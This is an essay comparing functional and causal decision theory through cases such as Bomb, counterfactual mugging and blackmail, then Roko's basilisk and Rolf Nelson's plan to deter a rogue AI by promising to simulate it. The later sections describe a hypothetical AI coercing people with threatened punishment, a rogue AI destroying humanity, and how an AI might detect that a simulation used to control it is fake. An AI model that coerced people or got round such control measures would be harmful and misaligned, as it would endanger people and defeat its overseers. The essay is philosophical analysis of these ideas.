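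Many people find paying much less absurd than taking Left, although both acts are pure losses by the time the agent performs them. The presentation also affects people's judgments. According to LessWrong's page on the case, Yudkowsky thinks most people agree to pay if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers. One reader of Nesov's post proposed a version with higher stakes, in which Omega would have revealed how to build a safe superintelligence if the coin had landed the other way, but now wants the agent to murder 15 people. Another replied that anyone who seemed to face this choice was more likely to have gone insane.

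Another objection is that an updateless agent judges her policies by the beliefs she held before learning her situation. A reader of the post invented No-mega, which pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%. When Omega asks for the money, she knows she has met Omega, but an updateless theory still has her use her earlier probabilities. Similarly, taking Left in Bomb is the best policy only if the agent originally thought this sort of predictor much more likely than one who plants bombs for people who take Left.

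### The defence that the policy is best in advance

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), another LessWrong post, agrees that FDT recommends Left and argues that this is the correct choice. An agent who would take Left keeps her life and her $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion trials. The post quotes the LessWrong user Vaniver, who likens MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski compares the objection to criticizing a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost.

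But the passengers and the gambler can't reconsider once they know the outcome, whereas the agent in Bomb chooses after finding out. MacAskill makes this point with the example of someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If she had to do what was best by her original beliefs, she would order avocado, which is plainly wrong.

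Demski replies that an updateless theory also recommends hummus. Even by the agent's original beliefs, the best policy is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. Here the best policy leads to the same choice as ordinary learning, because what she would order if she preferred avocado doesn't affect her lunch if she prefers hummus. In Bomb, what she would do on reading the note also affects what happens when there is no note, because the predictor considers that choice before deciding whether to plant the bomb.

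This answers the charge that an updateless agent ignores evidence, but it doesn't show that she should take Left. To justify that choice, she needs a reason to care about the trials in which the predictor was right, now that she knows she is not in one of them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no such reason. The blogger's post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (29 June 2026) argues that the rarity of the case is irrelevant, because decision theories are about which choices are rational, and a disposition can be worth having even if it sometimes produces irrational choices. The post makes the same point with an agent who cuts off a leg for no benefit.

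In his 2018 critique of FDT, Schwarz likewise distinguishes how an engineer should design an agent from what the agent should do. In a later comment, he proposes comparing theories by how well their followers do in the decision problems they face, regardless of how they came to face them. CDT generally does better by this test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right test.

Schwarz also describes a case in which the bad outcome is not rare, so a defender of FDT can't treat it as a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident, as she can with the bomb. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. A causal decision theorist with the same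 father could choose not to have children and live a better life, because he already exists. One reader objected that the story leads to a regress, since the father must also have had a reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz replied that father and son need not be certain to choose alike, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better.

### The defence that the agent may be the simulation

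Another defence is that the agent doesn't know there is a bomb in front of her. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives an example in which Omega tosses a fair coin, puts a man to sleep in one of two identical rooms depending on the result, and makes him forget what happened before he slept. When he wakes, he may take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. He should take it, because it is worth $4,950 on average. It would be pointless to ask what he should do given that the coin landed tails, since he can't tell how it landed. According to the post, MacAskill makes this mistake when he writes that the agent takes Left knowing that she will burn. The predictor's simulation of her reads the same note, so she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, taking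 Left hurts nobody and leaves the real agent with an empty box.

This resembles the argument that a causal decision theorist should one-box in Newcomb's problem if she has even 0.1% credence that she is the predictor's replica, but it is much weaker here. Suppose the agent cares only about what happens to the real person and expects to take Right. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, so both the simulation and the real agent will read the note, and she should give equal credence to being either one. Her expected loss is then V/2 if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right, so CDT recommends Right.

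If she instead expects to take Left, she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation, because a real agent who takes Left would almost never read such a note. Taking Right would then put a bomb in the box that the real agent is going to take, so CDT recommends Left. CDT thus recommends whichever box she already expects to take, much as it did for Eve with the serpent. Being unsure whether she is the simulation does not by itself give her a reason to take Left.

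Bentham's Bulldog gives two further answers. First, we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows she is not the simulation. Second, decision theorists usually assume that an agent is self-interested, and a self-interested simulation would have no reason to save someone else $100.

Some defenders reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must be conscious too, which makes the stipulation impossible. Others say that if the agent could tell that she was real, she would reason differently from the simulation, and the simulation would no longer predict her well. That doesn't follow, because an unconscious program could go through the same steps, including the false step "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation", and make the same choice. The agent could then infer from the stipulation that she is real, and the predictor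 would be just as accurate.

At least one sympathetic reader of MacAskill's post was troubled by the self-interest objection. A selfish agent would reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she chooses, and if she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The reader considered this a problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly are selfish in this way, but not for a theory of how to build an AI, since nobody needs to build a selfish one. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. The reader agreed, but thought that taking Right could still be rational if she hadn't committed.

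FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on this defence. If the predictor had studied the agent's brain instead of running a simulation, she would have no reason to think she was a simulation, but her choice and his forecast would still depend on the same procedure, so FDT would still recommend Left. The possibility of being the simulation may still make the recommendation easier to accept.

### The defence that the note changes the policies

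MacAskill compares two outputs, Left and Right. But if the agent may or may not find a note, and a note may report either forecast, her policy has to cover three situations. With two acts available in each, she has eight policies. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* works through them, and two matter most:

| What she finds | Contrary policy | Cautious policy |
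|---|---|---|
| No note | Left | Left |
| A note reporting a forecast of Left | Right | Left |
| A note reporting a forecast of Right | Left | Right |

An agent with the contrary policy does the opposite of whatever forecast the note reports, so every truthful note she reads reports a mistaken forecast. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion times can therefore almost never leave her a truthful note. He could still leave notes that rarely, whatever he expects her to do, and make sure they are nearly always true. The cautious policy is then best, because she almost always finds no note and takes an empty box for free, and if she does read about a bomb, she pays $100 and lives. On this reading, FDT implies that she should take Right, which is also MacAskill's view.

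The scenario also leaves unclear what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty box, it takes Left, as anyone would. A real agent who then finds a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless theory lets her take Right, because the predictor never simulated her choice on seeing a bomb. MacAskill's verdict follows only if the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb or reading the note. The predictor must also make this forecast before deciding whether to leave the note. He could show the note to the simulation and leave it for the real agent only if the simulation took Right.

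The description therefore leaves something out, but a critic can add it in a sentence. Demski objects more generally that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents would predictably come to face it, because that procedure supplies the probabilities for judging their policies. To put an agent who would take Left in front of a bomb, one would have to wait for the predictor to err. With one trial every second, that would take on average about two million times the age of the universe.

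Demski concludes that the critics and the defenders have different decision problems in mind. If the agent were told only that Left would kill her and Right would cost $100, CDT and EDT would treat her situation exactly as they treat Bomb, but FDT would treat it as a different problem and recommend Right.

In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one reader goes further and denies that the story should be read as describing something real, arguing that if the agent would take Left, the scene with the bomb exists almost entirely in the predictor's imagination. Another reader answers that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. Schwarz responds to a similar argument in much the same way, saying he is sure that he is the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The critics have the stronger argument, because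 FDT prescribes a choice in the rare real case as well as in the imagined ones, and the predictor's accuracy depends on the agent making that choice in both.

FDT's defenders have a stronger argument when they point out how much certainty the story requires. Suppose the agent initially thought there was a one in 10,000 chance that the predictor would plant a bomb regardless of what she would do. If V is $10 million, a policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of $1,000, and FDT recommends paying the $100. Almost anyone actually in that room would have at least this much doubt, so the objection applies only to an agent who is more certain of the story than almost any real person would be.

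### Bomb* and the theory of commitment

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 July 2026, presents a repaired version called Bomb*. The last person in the universe is at home with two transparent boxes. Right contains a glitter bomb, which would take her hours to clean up. Left contains either nothing or a live bomb, and she can see the bomb. Omega, now long dead, predicted what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and put one there only if it predicted that she would take Right. Its error rate in this situation is one in a trillion trillion.

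Bomb* removes the note and the simulation and makes clear what Omega predicted. It also replaces the $100, which would be of little use to the last person in the universe, with hours of cleaning up glitter. The cautious policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb doesn't help here, because Omega plants a bomb if it predicts that the agent would follow that policy. FDT recommends Left unless the agent would rather clean up the glitter than accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death.

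Schmied accepts this verdict but explains it differently. Everyone agrees that an agent can gain by committing in advance, for example to refuse a blackmailer who would leave her alone if he foresaw the refusal. Schmied suggests a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who makes it will behave as FDT recommends. On this view, FDT is a theory of which commitments to make and keep, while decision theory remains the study of which choices are rational. Schmied imagines the agent in Bomb* weeping, reaching for the glitter bomb and finding that she can't betray her past self. She takes Left and dies out of loyalty to a commitment that happened to turn out badly.

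This makes her behaviour easier to understand, since people sometimes keep promises even when doing so harms them terribly. It also fits MacAskill's complaint that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He prefers to use CDT to assess acts and character separately, so it can be right to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas even though each act of cooperation is a mistake. Schmied objects that this fails in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging. The coin was always going to land the way it did, so once the agent knows the result, even a disposition to pay doesn't benefit her.

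Schmied claims too much in calling the great commitment tautologically good. An agent has an ordinary causal reason to commit herself before someone predicts her, but if Omega has already made its prediction, her commitment can't affect whether there is a bomb. Schmied answers that no one has yet predicted real people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true, but Omega in Bomb* is long dead, and the story doesn't specify whether the agent committed herself while it was still alive.

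Schwarz explained in 2022 why commitment is uncontroversial. An agent who binds her future self to take one box turns that self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. A causal decision theorist can welcome that. But if the agent in Bomb* is bound in this way, her death doesn't show that Left was the rational choice, because she didn't choose it. If she is still free to choose, she needs a reason to keep the commitment, and critics of FDT deny that she has one.

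Wei Dai objected from the other side, in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Schmied's post. He did not want to concede the word "rational" to the critics, since there might still be a theory under which one should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that the proposal was mainly meant to start a conversation, and that one could equally say that rationality has two parts. Schmied thinks the commitment reading ultimately fails as a complete account. His later sequence of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, treats it as a starting point and argues that the full view depends on metaphysical claims, which he defends. Another supporter of FDT admitted in the comments on Schmied's post that its defenders still have to explain what someone who really is in the situation should do, and why.

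### Whether FDT gives any verdict

FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function returned something other than what it does return. Bentham's Bulldog's main complaint, which is separate from the bomb case, is that there is usually no fact about this. Suppose a predictor uses a program that resembles the agent's decision procedure but isn't identical to it. Bentham's Bulldog sees nothing that could settle whether the program would have returned "two boxes" if the agent's procedure had, and concludes that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

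One could instead use ordinary probabilities and ask what the program probably returns given what the agent's procedure returns. But this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT, which would recommend not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, a result FDT was supposed to avoid.

Schwarz had raised related difficulties in 2018. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing would therefore imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT has a different output for one problem may keep its outputs for all other problems fixed. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act in one situation because a different act has advantages in another. He suggests that she instead suppose only that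 she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is at least possible.

MacAskill argues there may be no fact about whether the predictor and the agent run the same algorithm, even when the predictor runs a simulation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different algorithms if they use it as we do. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes and our ways of interpreting them. A looser standard of sameness could count too many things as running the agent's algorithm. Some part of the American economy might happen to match her procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

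*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators depend on the same underlying function, whatever anyone takes the signs to mean, and that the foreign one just performs an extra step. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post cites David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Under that account, the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Demski grants that FDT lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow from a different output. He calls this a grave difficulty but thinks other theories face it too. In his view, physics is mathematics, so CDT's suppositions about what would physically happen are ultimately about mathematics as well. EDT faces the problem when an agent is a computer program that can prove what it will do.

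Bentham's Bulldog writes that there is "literally no situation" in which FDT yields an answer, but also that it tells people to set themselves on fire. Taken literally, these claims contradict each other. If FDT gives no verdicts, it doesn't recommend burning to death, and Bomb can't be used against it. The claims are compatible if the blogger means that FDT is unfinished, and that finishing it as its supporters intend would produce an absurd theory. The post's use of "supposedly" to describe the recommendations FDT gives favors this reading.

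Whether the combined argument works depends on the version of the case. MacAskill's predictor runs a simulation that fails only once in a trillion trillion times, so someone who thinks FDT gives no verdict only when the resemblance is imperfect can still use Bomb against it. This is harder for someone who accepts MacAskill's own argument about the calculators, which would imply that FDT gives no verdict about his predictor either. Bomb* is clearer about what Omega predicted but no longer specifies how, so a critic has to assume that Omega used a method to which FDT applies.

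A critic can avoid the problem by directing the two objections at different parts of the theory. The objection that FDT is indefinite concerns the claim that a choice and a forecast can depend on the same function. Bomb concerns updatelessness, which Demski points out can be defined without supposing any mathematical falsehoods. One draws the decision problem as a tree that branches on chance and on the agent's possible observations, then picks the policy with the highest expected value at the root. If the predictor almost always matches the agent's policy, the best policy in Bomb is still to take Left. A defender who thinks FDT clearly recommends one-boxing against a simulating predictor can't reply that it is too unfinished to give a recommendation in Bomb, since both recommendations depend on the same link between the agent's choice and the simulation.

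## Roko's basilisk: a threat from an AI that does not yet exist

Roko's basilisk involves an agent that doesn't exist yet and may never exist, whereas the predictor in Bomb died long before the agent's choice. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew it was possible but did too little to help create it. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts people in danger. Most of its first readers rejected it, for good reasons. It still comes up in debates about decision theory because some people treat it as a reductio of the theories that Yudkowsky developed.

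### The argument

The AI that Roko had in mind was a benevolent one. Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build an AI guided by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which means roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument has seven premises:

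1. People will one day build a superintelligent AI that wants what is best for humanity.
2. The AI would prefer to have existed sooner, because about 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them.
3. It can work out what particular people in its past knew and did, and can punish them or simulations of them.
4. Those people care what happens to their simulations.
5. Some of them can predict, before the AI exists, whether it will punish.
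6. Enough of those who expect punishment will give more to outweigh the harm of punishing the rest.
7. The AI follows a decision theory that treats this benefit as a reason to punish, even though people gave or withheld their money long ago.

The argument concludes that the AI will punish people who knew and did not help, and that anyone who foresees this should help.

Only the last premise is purely about decision theory, though decision theory also bears on whether people should give in to a threat. The other premises concern technology, the AI's values, personal identity and human psychology.

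For a person living now, the threat involves only ordinary causation. If she keeps her money, the AI will later find out and punish her, so even under CDT she should give if she is confident enough of this. Only the AI has to reason acausally. An AI following CDT would gain nothing by punishing anyone, because it can't change what people have already done. Roko relied on timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. An AI following TDT might reason that anyone who predicts it accurately is in effect running part of its own decision procedure. Its choice to punish and her expectation of punishment would then be correlated, like the choices of twins in the prisoner's dilemma.

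Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind unless its design ruled out such punishments. For donors who were already worried, he proposed buying a lottery ticket. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the buyer wins in some branch of the universe, so if she has firmly resolved to donate her winnings, some version of her gives a fortune.

### The deletion and the ban

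According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, Roko published the post on 23 July 2010 and Yudkowsky deleted it, along with the discussion, within about four hours. Yudkowsky also called Roko an idiot and banned the topic from the site until October 2015. Roko had mentioned that someone at the institute was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky cited harm to readers in his deletion notice.

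Many people concluded that LessWrong's users believed the argument, or that someone had used it to raise money. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) corrects both claims. Other users promptly rejected Roko's main points, and Roko was arguing against building the AI. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Bensinger thinks people saw the claim that this AI would punish those who didn't help build it and mistook it for advice to help. He notes that the sites repeating the story never cite anyone who gave that advice.

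Popular versions also change the AI. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* says that people who help create the AI guarantee their own obsolescence, whereas Roko described an AI that the institute would have counted as a success.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant of the argument might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. He came to regard the deletion as a huge mistake. The deletion drew attention to the idea, and the ban removed many of the counterarguments that would have reassured worried readers. In a 2016 survey of about 1,600 people connected with LessWrong, 79.4% said they had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 11.8% said they had, but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% said yes without that qualification. The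 respondents were self-selected, so the figures are rough. The worry is treatable, and RationalWiki points out that therapists are used to helping people with fears they know are unreasonable.

### Which premise to reject

Roko's own argument was a reductio of the AI's goal. He took TDT for granted and inferred that an AI guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes would do something monstrous. Some readers instead blamed the decision theory. They argued that anyone whose framework leads to the basilisk should give up that framework, even if they can't find the faulty step, just as one can reject a proof of God's existence without knowing where it goes wrong. Others replied that many important ideas seem absurd at first, so absurdity may help people decide what is worth studying but doesn't settle what is true.

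If the conclusion is false, it follows only that at least one of the seven premises is false. To show that the theory is at fault, a critic would have to show that it recommends punishment even without the more doubtful premises.

It doesn't. Suppose the AI follows FDT and considers what would happen if its procedure returned "punish". People who had modelled it accurately would have expected punishment, but this helps the AI only if some of them gave more as a result. Let r be the proportion who give in, g what the AI gains from each of them, and c what it costs the AI to punish each of the others. A policy of punishing is worthwhile only if

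r × g > (1 − r) × c

or equivalently if r is greater than c/(c + g). If nobody gives in, the policy has a cost and no benefit, and FDT recommends against it. A benevolent AI would also count its victims' suffering as part of c. So the theory recommends punishment only if people are sufficiently inclined to obey, and no one has shown that followers of TDT or FDT would be.

Critics who think FDT gives verdicts only when a predictor simulates the agent exactly, as Bentham's Bulldog does, can't use the basilisk as an objection to FDT. Nobody imagining a superintelligence comes close to simulating it exactly, so on their view FDT gives no verdict about the basilisk.

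### Why it can pay to ignore threats

The main reply to the basilisk is that nobody has a reason to threaten a person who predictably ignores threats. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and has written a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that he will pay.

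| | He would pay | He would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | He loses $1,000 and she gains $1,000 | Each loses $1,000,000 |
| She does not run it | No change | No change |

Under CDT and EDT, he should pay once the program is running, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs it. Under FDT, he should refuse, because if his decision procedure returned "refuse", she would have foreseen that and not run the program. If her predictions were imperfect, the threat would be worth making only if she were about 99.9% sure that he would pay.

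FDT recommends refusing only in some cases. Suppose there is a probability e that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then has an expected loss of $1,000,000e, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. If e is 0.09%, for example, refusing loses $900 on average, so FDT recommends it. If e is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. The reply therefore works only against someone whose decision to make a threat depends closely enough on how the victim would respond.

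Soares and Fallenstein argue that followers of CDT ought to see the appeal of refusing to pay. In their version, a researcher can release a computer virus that will crash the stock market unless an AI trader pays $100 million. The crash would cost both the researcher and the AI at least $150 million. Under CDT, the AI should pay once the virus is out, but anyone designing such an AI should build one that would refuse.

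CDT recommends something different if the researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher's forecast is based on the original code, which the AI can no longer affect, so under CDT, rewriting only adds the risk of being unable to pay if the virus comes. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the AI might pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. FDT recommends rewriting, because the program that the researcher is studying would make the same decision.

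The basilisk is easier to resist than this because anyone reading about it now can decide how to respond before the AI exists. Even under CDT, she can have a reason to resolve to ignore such threats if the AI might later base its treatment of her on that resolution.

However, the reply assumes that the party making the threat adjusts to the victim. In the table, the blackmailer waits to see what kind of person the agent is. If he knew she would run her program whatever his policy, he would be better off paying. An AI might similarly commit to punishing people whatever their policy, hoping they would foresee this and give in. Paying and being threatened is a stable outcome, and so is refusing and being left alone, because neither party could do better by changing policy alone. The table doesn't determine which of these outcomes rational agents would reach.

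When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, he said it was obvious that agents should make acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail, though he acknowledged that he could not yet prove this formally. The reply is therefore a good reason to expect FDT agents to resist the basilisk, but not a proof that all of them will.

### Refusing once the threat is real

Critics of FDT agree that it is useful to be known as someone who refuses to give in to threats, but deny that this makes refusing rational once a threat has arrived. In Schwarz's example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If she blackmails him, he does better to pay than to expose her, which would reveal his secret and hurt them both. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. She would have left him alone if she had thought him irrational enough to ruin them both. Schwarz concludes that being irrational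 can be an advantage.

Schwarz's case against refusing is strongest when the blackmailer wants only $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The victim will never be in a similar position again, so he has no reputation to protect. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so she might threaten someone who would refuse. FDT tells the victim to refuse and accept ruin, because people who would refuse to pay rarely receive such threats. Schwarz replies that this victim has already been threatened and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

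In Mechanical Blackmail, suppose a million people face a blackmailer who wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay. If they all have a policy of paying, they lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. If they all have a policy of refusing, 900 of them receive threats and lose $1 million each, or $900 million in total. Refusing is the better policy for the group, but each of those 900 people could have escaped by paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the policy by its results for all million people, while Schwarz judges the choice by its results for the people who actually have to make it.

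Schwarz adds that FDT's followers would do badly in a world where someone punished people for following it. When Bentham's Bulldog made the same point, a defender of FDT replied that one can imagine a world that punishes the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that dilemma and not on the theory behind the choice. Blackmail is fair in their sense, so this restriction doesn't settle the dispute about it. The two sides still disagree about whether to count the people who were never threatened.

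Schwarz also argues that we can make agents resistant to blackmail without changing their decision theory. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin Stormy than submit to her, refusing is the right choice under CDT. In Mechanical Blackmail, the agent would have to value not giving in at more than $999,000. Schwarz points out that vengeful followers of CDT would rarely be blackmailed either, though for a world like ours he would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

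If an AI wanted to punish people who had not helped it as an end in itself, CDT would recommend the punishment whether or not the threat had ever influenced anyone. A sufficiently cruel AI could therefore act as the basilisk does without following TDT or FDT. But it would no longer be the benevolent AI that Roko described, and a critic could not blame a decision theory for the punishment.

Schwarz's objection does little to support the basilisk argument, because it concerns someone who has received a threat and can escape it by paying, whereas nobody has received a threat from a future AI.

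### Carrying out the punishment

Once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources without making it exist any sooner. This answers the basilisk if the AI follows CDT and doesn't value revenge. Yudkowsky recognized that the answer is incomplete, because theories that recommend cooperating with a twin also allow an agent to carry out a threat so that people could have predicted it would.

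But even an AI following such a theory would prefer that people believe the threat without its having to punish anyone. To know that it wasn't bluffing, a person would have to understand its reasoning in detail. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth could do this, even someone who was trying to be blackmailed. The PDF could at least send Dr. Evil a letter he knew was truthful, but a person worrying about the basilisk has to imagine both the AI and its threat, and what she imagines has no reliable connection with what any real AI would do. This also answers the fear that merely hearing the argument makes someone a target, since a vague idea of a vengeful AI is not an accurate model of one.

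The AI would also have trouble modelling her. RationalWiki points out that reconstructing someone who died long ago would require information that no longer exists. If she doesn't regard a simulation as herself, the threat gives her no selfish reason to obey.

### Pascal's wager and rival AIs

A believer might admit that all this makes the basilisk very improbable but reply that the punishment would be terrible enough to outweigh the low probability. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that one should live as a Christian even if God's existence is unlikely, because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward or punishment is infinite. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the two arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion, meaning a secular commitment that takes a religious form.

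The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The same objection applies to the basilisk, because there are many possible AIs. RationalWiki mentions the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its tortured existence and takes revenge. Anyone who expected an AI like that should try to prevent it. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that it is just as easy to imagine an AI with the opposite demands. In 2020 Roko himself said that the basilisk fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager.

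Let p be the probability of an AI that punishes people for not helping, and q the probability of one that punishes people for helping. Suppose both punishments are equally bad, with a disvalue of H, and that helping costs k. Helping is then worthwhile only if

(p − q) × H > k

If H is a billion times k, p has to exceed q by more than one in a billion. Nobody can estimate either probability anywhere near that precisely. If the two are equal, helping requires a sacrifice and has no expected benefit, however terrible the punishments are.

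The two probabilities, p and q, need not be exactly equal. An AI may be more likely to favour the people who helped to build it, but it could do so without torturing everyone else, and rushing to build one could make a harmful AI more likely. At most, this possible favouritism shows that p and q are hard to compare, which is a poor reason to give away all one's money.

This part of the argument is no more a problem for FDT than for CDT and EDT, which also multiply values by probabilities. A causal decision theorist who thought p exceeded q by enough would also have to help. If it is absurd to let a tiny probability of an enormous harm govern someone's life, all three theories have this problem, at least if they allow values that large.

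The basilisk is a weaker threat than Pascal's wager in one respect. God's punishment of unbelievers doesn't depend on whether the threat would persuade anyone, but Roko's AI punishes only because it expects threats to work. If people reliably ignore the threat, the AI has no reason to punish them.

### What the basilisk refutes

The basilisk is a successful reductio of its seven premises taken together, but it doesn't refute TDT or FDT. These theories recommend punishment only if people can predict the AI accurately and enough of them would give in, and those are the argument's weakest premises. The basilisk doesn't refute Roko's own target either, because an AI that cared about people would have to treat their torture as a serious harm, and it would gain little by threatening people who couldn't tell whether it was bluffing.

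The verdict would change if someone proved that agents following one of these theories must give in to such threats. That would be a serious objection, because the theory's supporters recommend it partly for its resistance to blackmail. Until then, critics of FDT do better to use Schwarz's $1 case. Both sides agree that FDT tells the victim to refuse, so they can argue about whether that is absurd without first agreeing about superintelligence.

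## Deterring a rogue AI with simulated copies

In 2007, three years before Roko described a future AI that threatens people living now, Rolf Nelson proposed that people living now should threaten a future AI. He asked readers of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, to suppose that in 2040 people will either build a friendly AI, and all will be well, or accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to perform some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI will be about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson also assumed that nothing anyone does now can make the friendly AI more likely.

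Nelson planned to promise, loudly and publicly, that if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it in about 2050 to copy the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. He would run the copy until it believed it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it chose to do so, he would shut it down before it finished calculating C. If it spared humanity and found a harmless way to calculate C, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read this promise on the internet, so it wouldn't know whether it was the real one in 2040 or the copy in 2050, and it might spare the Earth to be safe.

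The plan challenges the prediction that a rogue superintelligence would have no reason to spare anyone, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the book's online supplement, they consider several worries an AI might have about simulations and doubt that any is plausible enough to make it spare us. If Nelson is right, a promise that requires few resources could give the AI a reason to spare us.

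Bostrom later called the general idea anthropic capture. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Bostrom lists this among methods for controlling what an AI can do, along with confining it and limiting its abilities.

### How likely the AI is to be a copy

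The rogue AI is in much the same position as Dr. Evil, but Elga's indifference principle doesn't settle what the AI should believe, because it and its copy belong to different possible worlds. The real rogue AI exists only if people failed to build a friendly AI first, and the copy exists only if they succeeded. The AI's credence that it is a copy therefore depends on how likely it thinks people were to succeed and keep the promise.

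Suppose a rogue AI starts with a 50% credence that people will release it and a 1% credence that they will instead build a friendly AI and run one copy of the rogue AI. On finding itself about to take over the Earth, it should be about 2% confident that it is the copy. Whether more copies would raise that credence depends on the dispute about Adam and Eve. Under the self-indication assumption, a million copies would make the AI more than 99.99% confident that it is one of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, with a reference class containing only AIs in exactly this position, its credence would stay at 2%. If the universe is so large that both outcomes happen somewhere, the indifference principle applies, and the number of copies matters.

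The AI might also find evidence that it is real. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives several examples, in reply to a cruder plan that they have heard from senior people at AI companies. Developers would train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations, so that it never knew when it had reached the real world. But the real world contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and its physics and evolved primates explain how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a superhumanly clever stock trade, simulators would have to fake the response of a market full of human minds.

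Nelson's simulators would be better equipped because they would have a superintelligence of their own. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that for at least some AIs, a simulation can be indistinguishable from reality. Such an AI could know that people run these simulations, have a fairly complete picture of the world, and still be unsure whether it is in a simulation. However, Nelson's simulators would have to copy an AI that nobody in their world ever built, a problem the Philosophy Defense Force did not have because it could copy a living man.

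### What a copy can lose

In a 2010 online discussion of the plan, one participant gave the choice some numbers:

| | The AI is real | The AI is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | −10 | +10 |
| It defies the threat | +50 | −100 |

At even odds, complying has an expected value of 0 and defying has one of −25, so the AI should comply.

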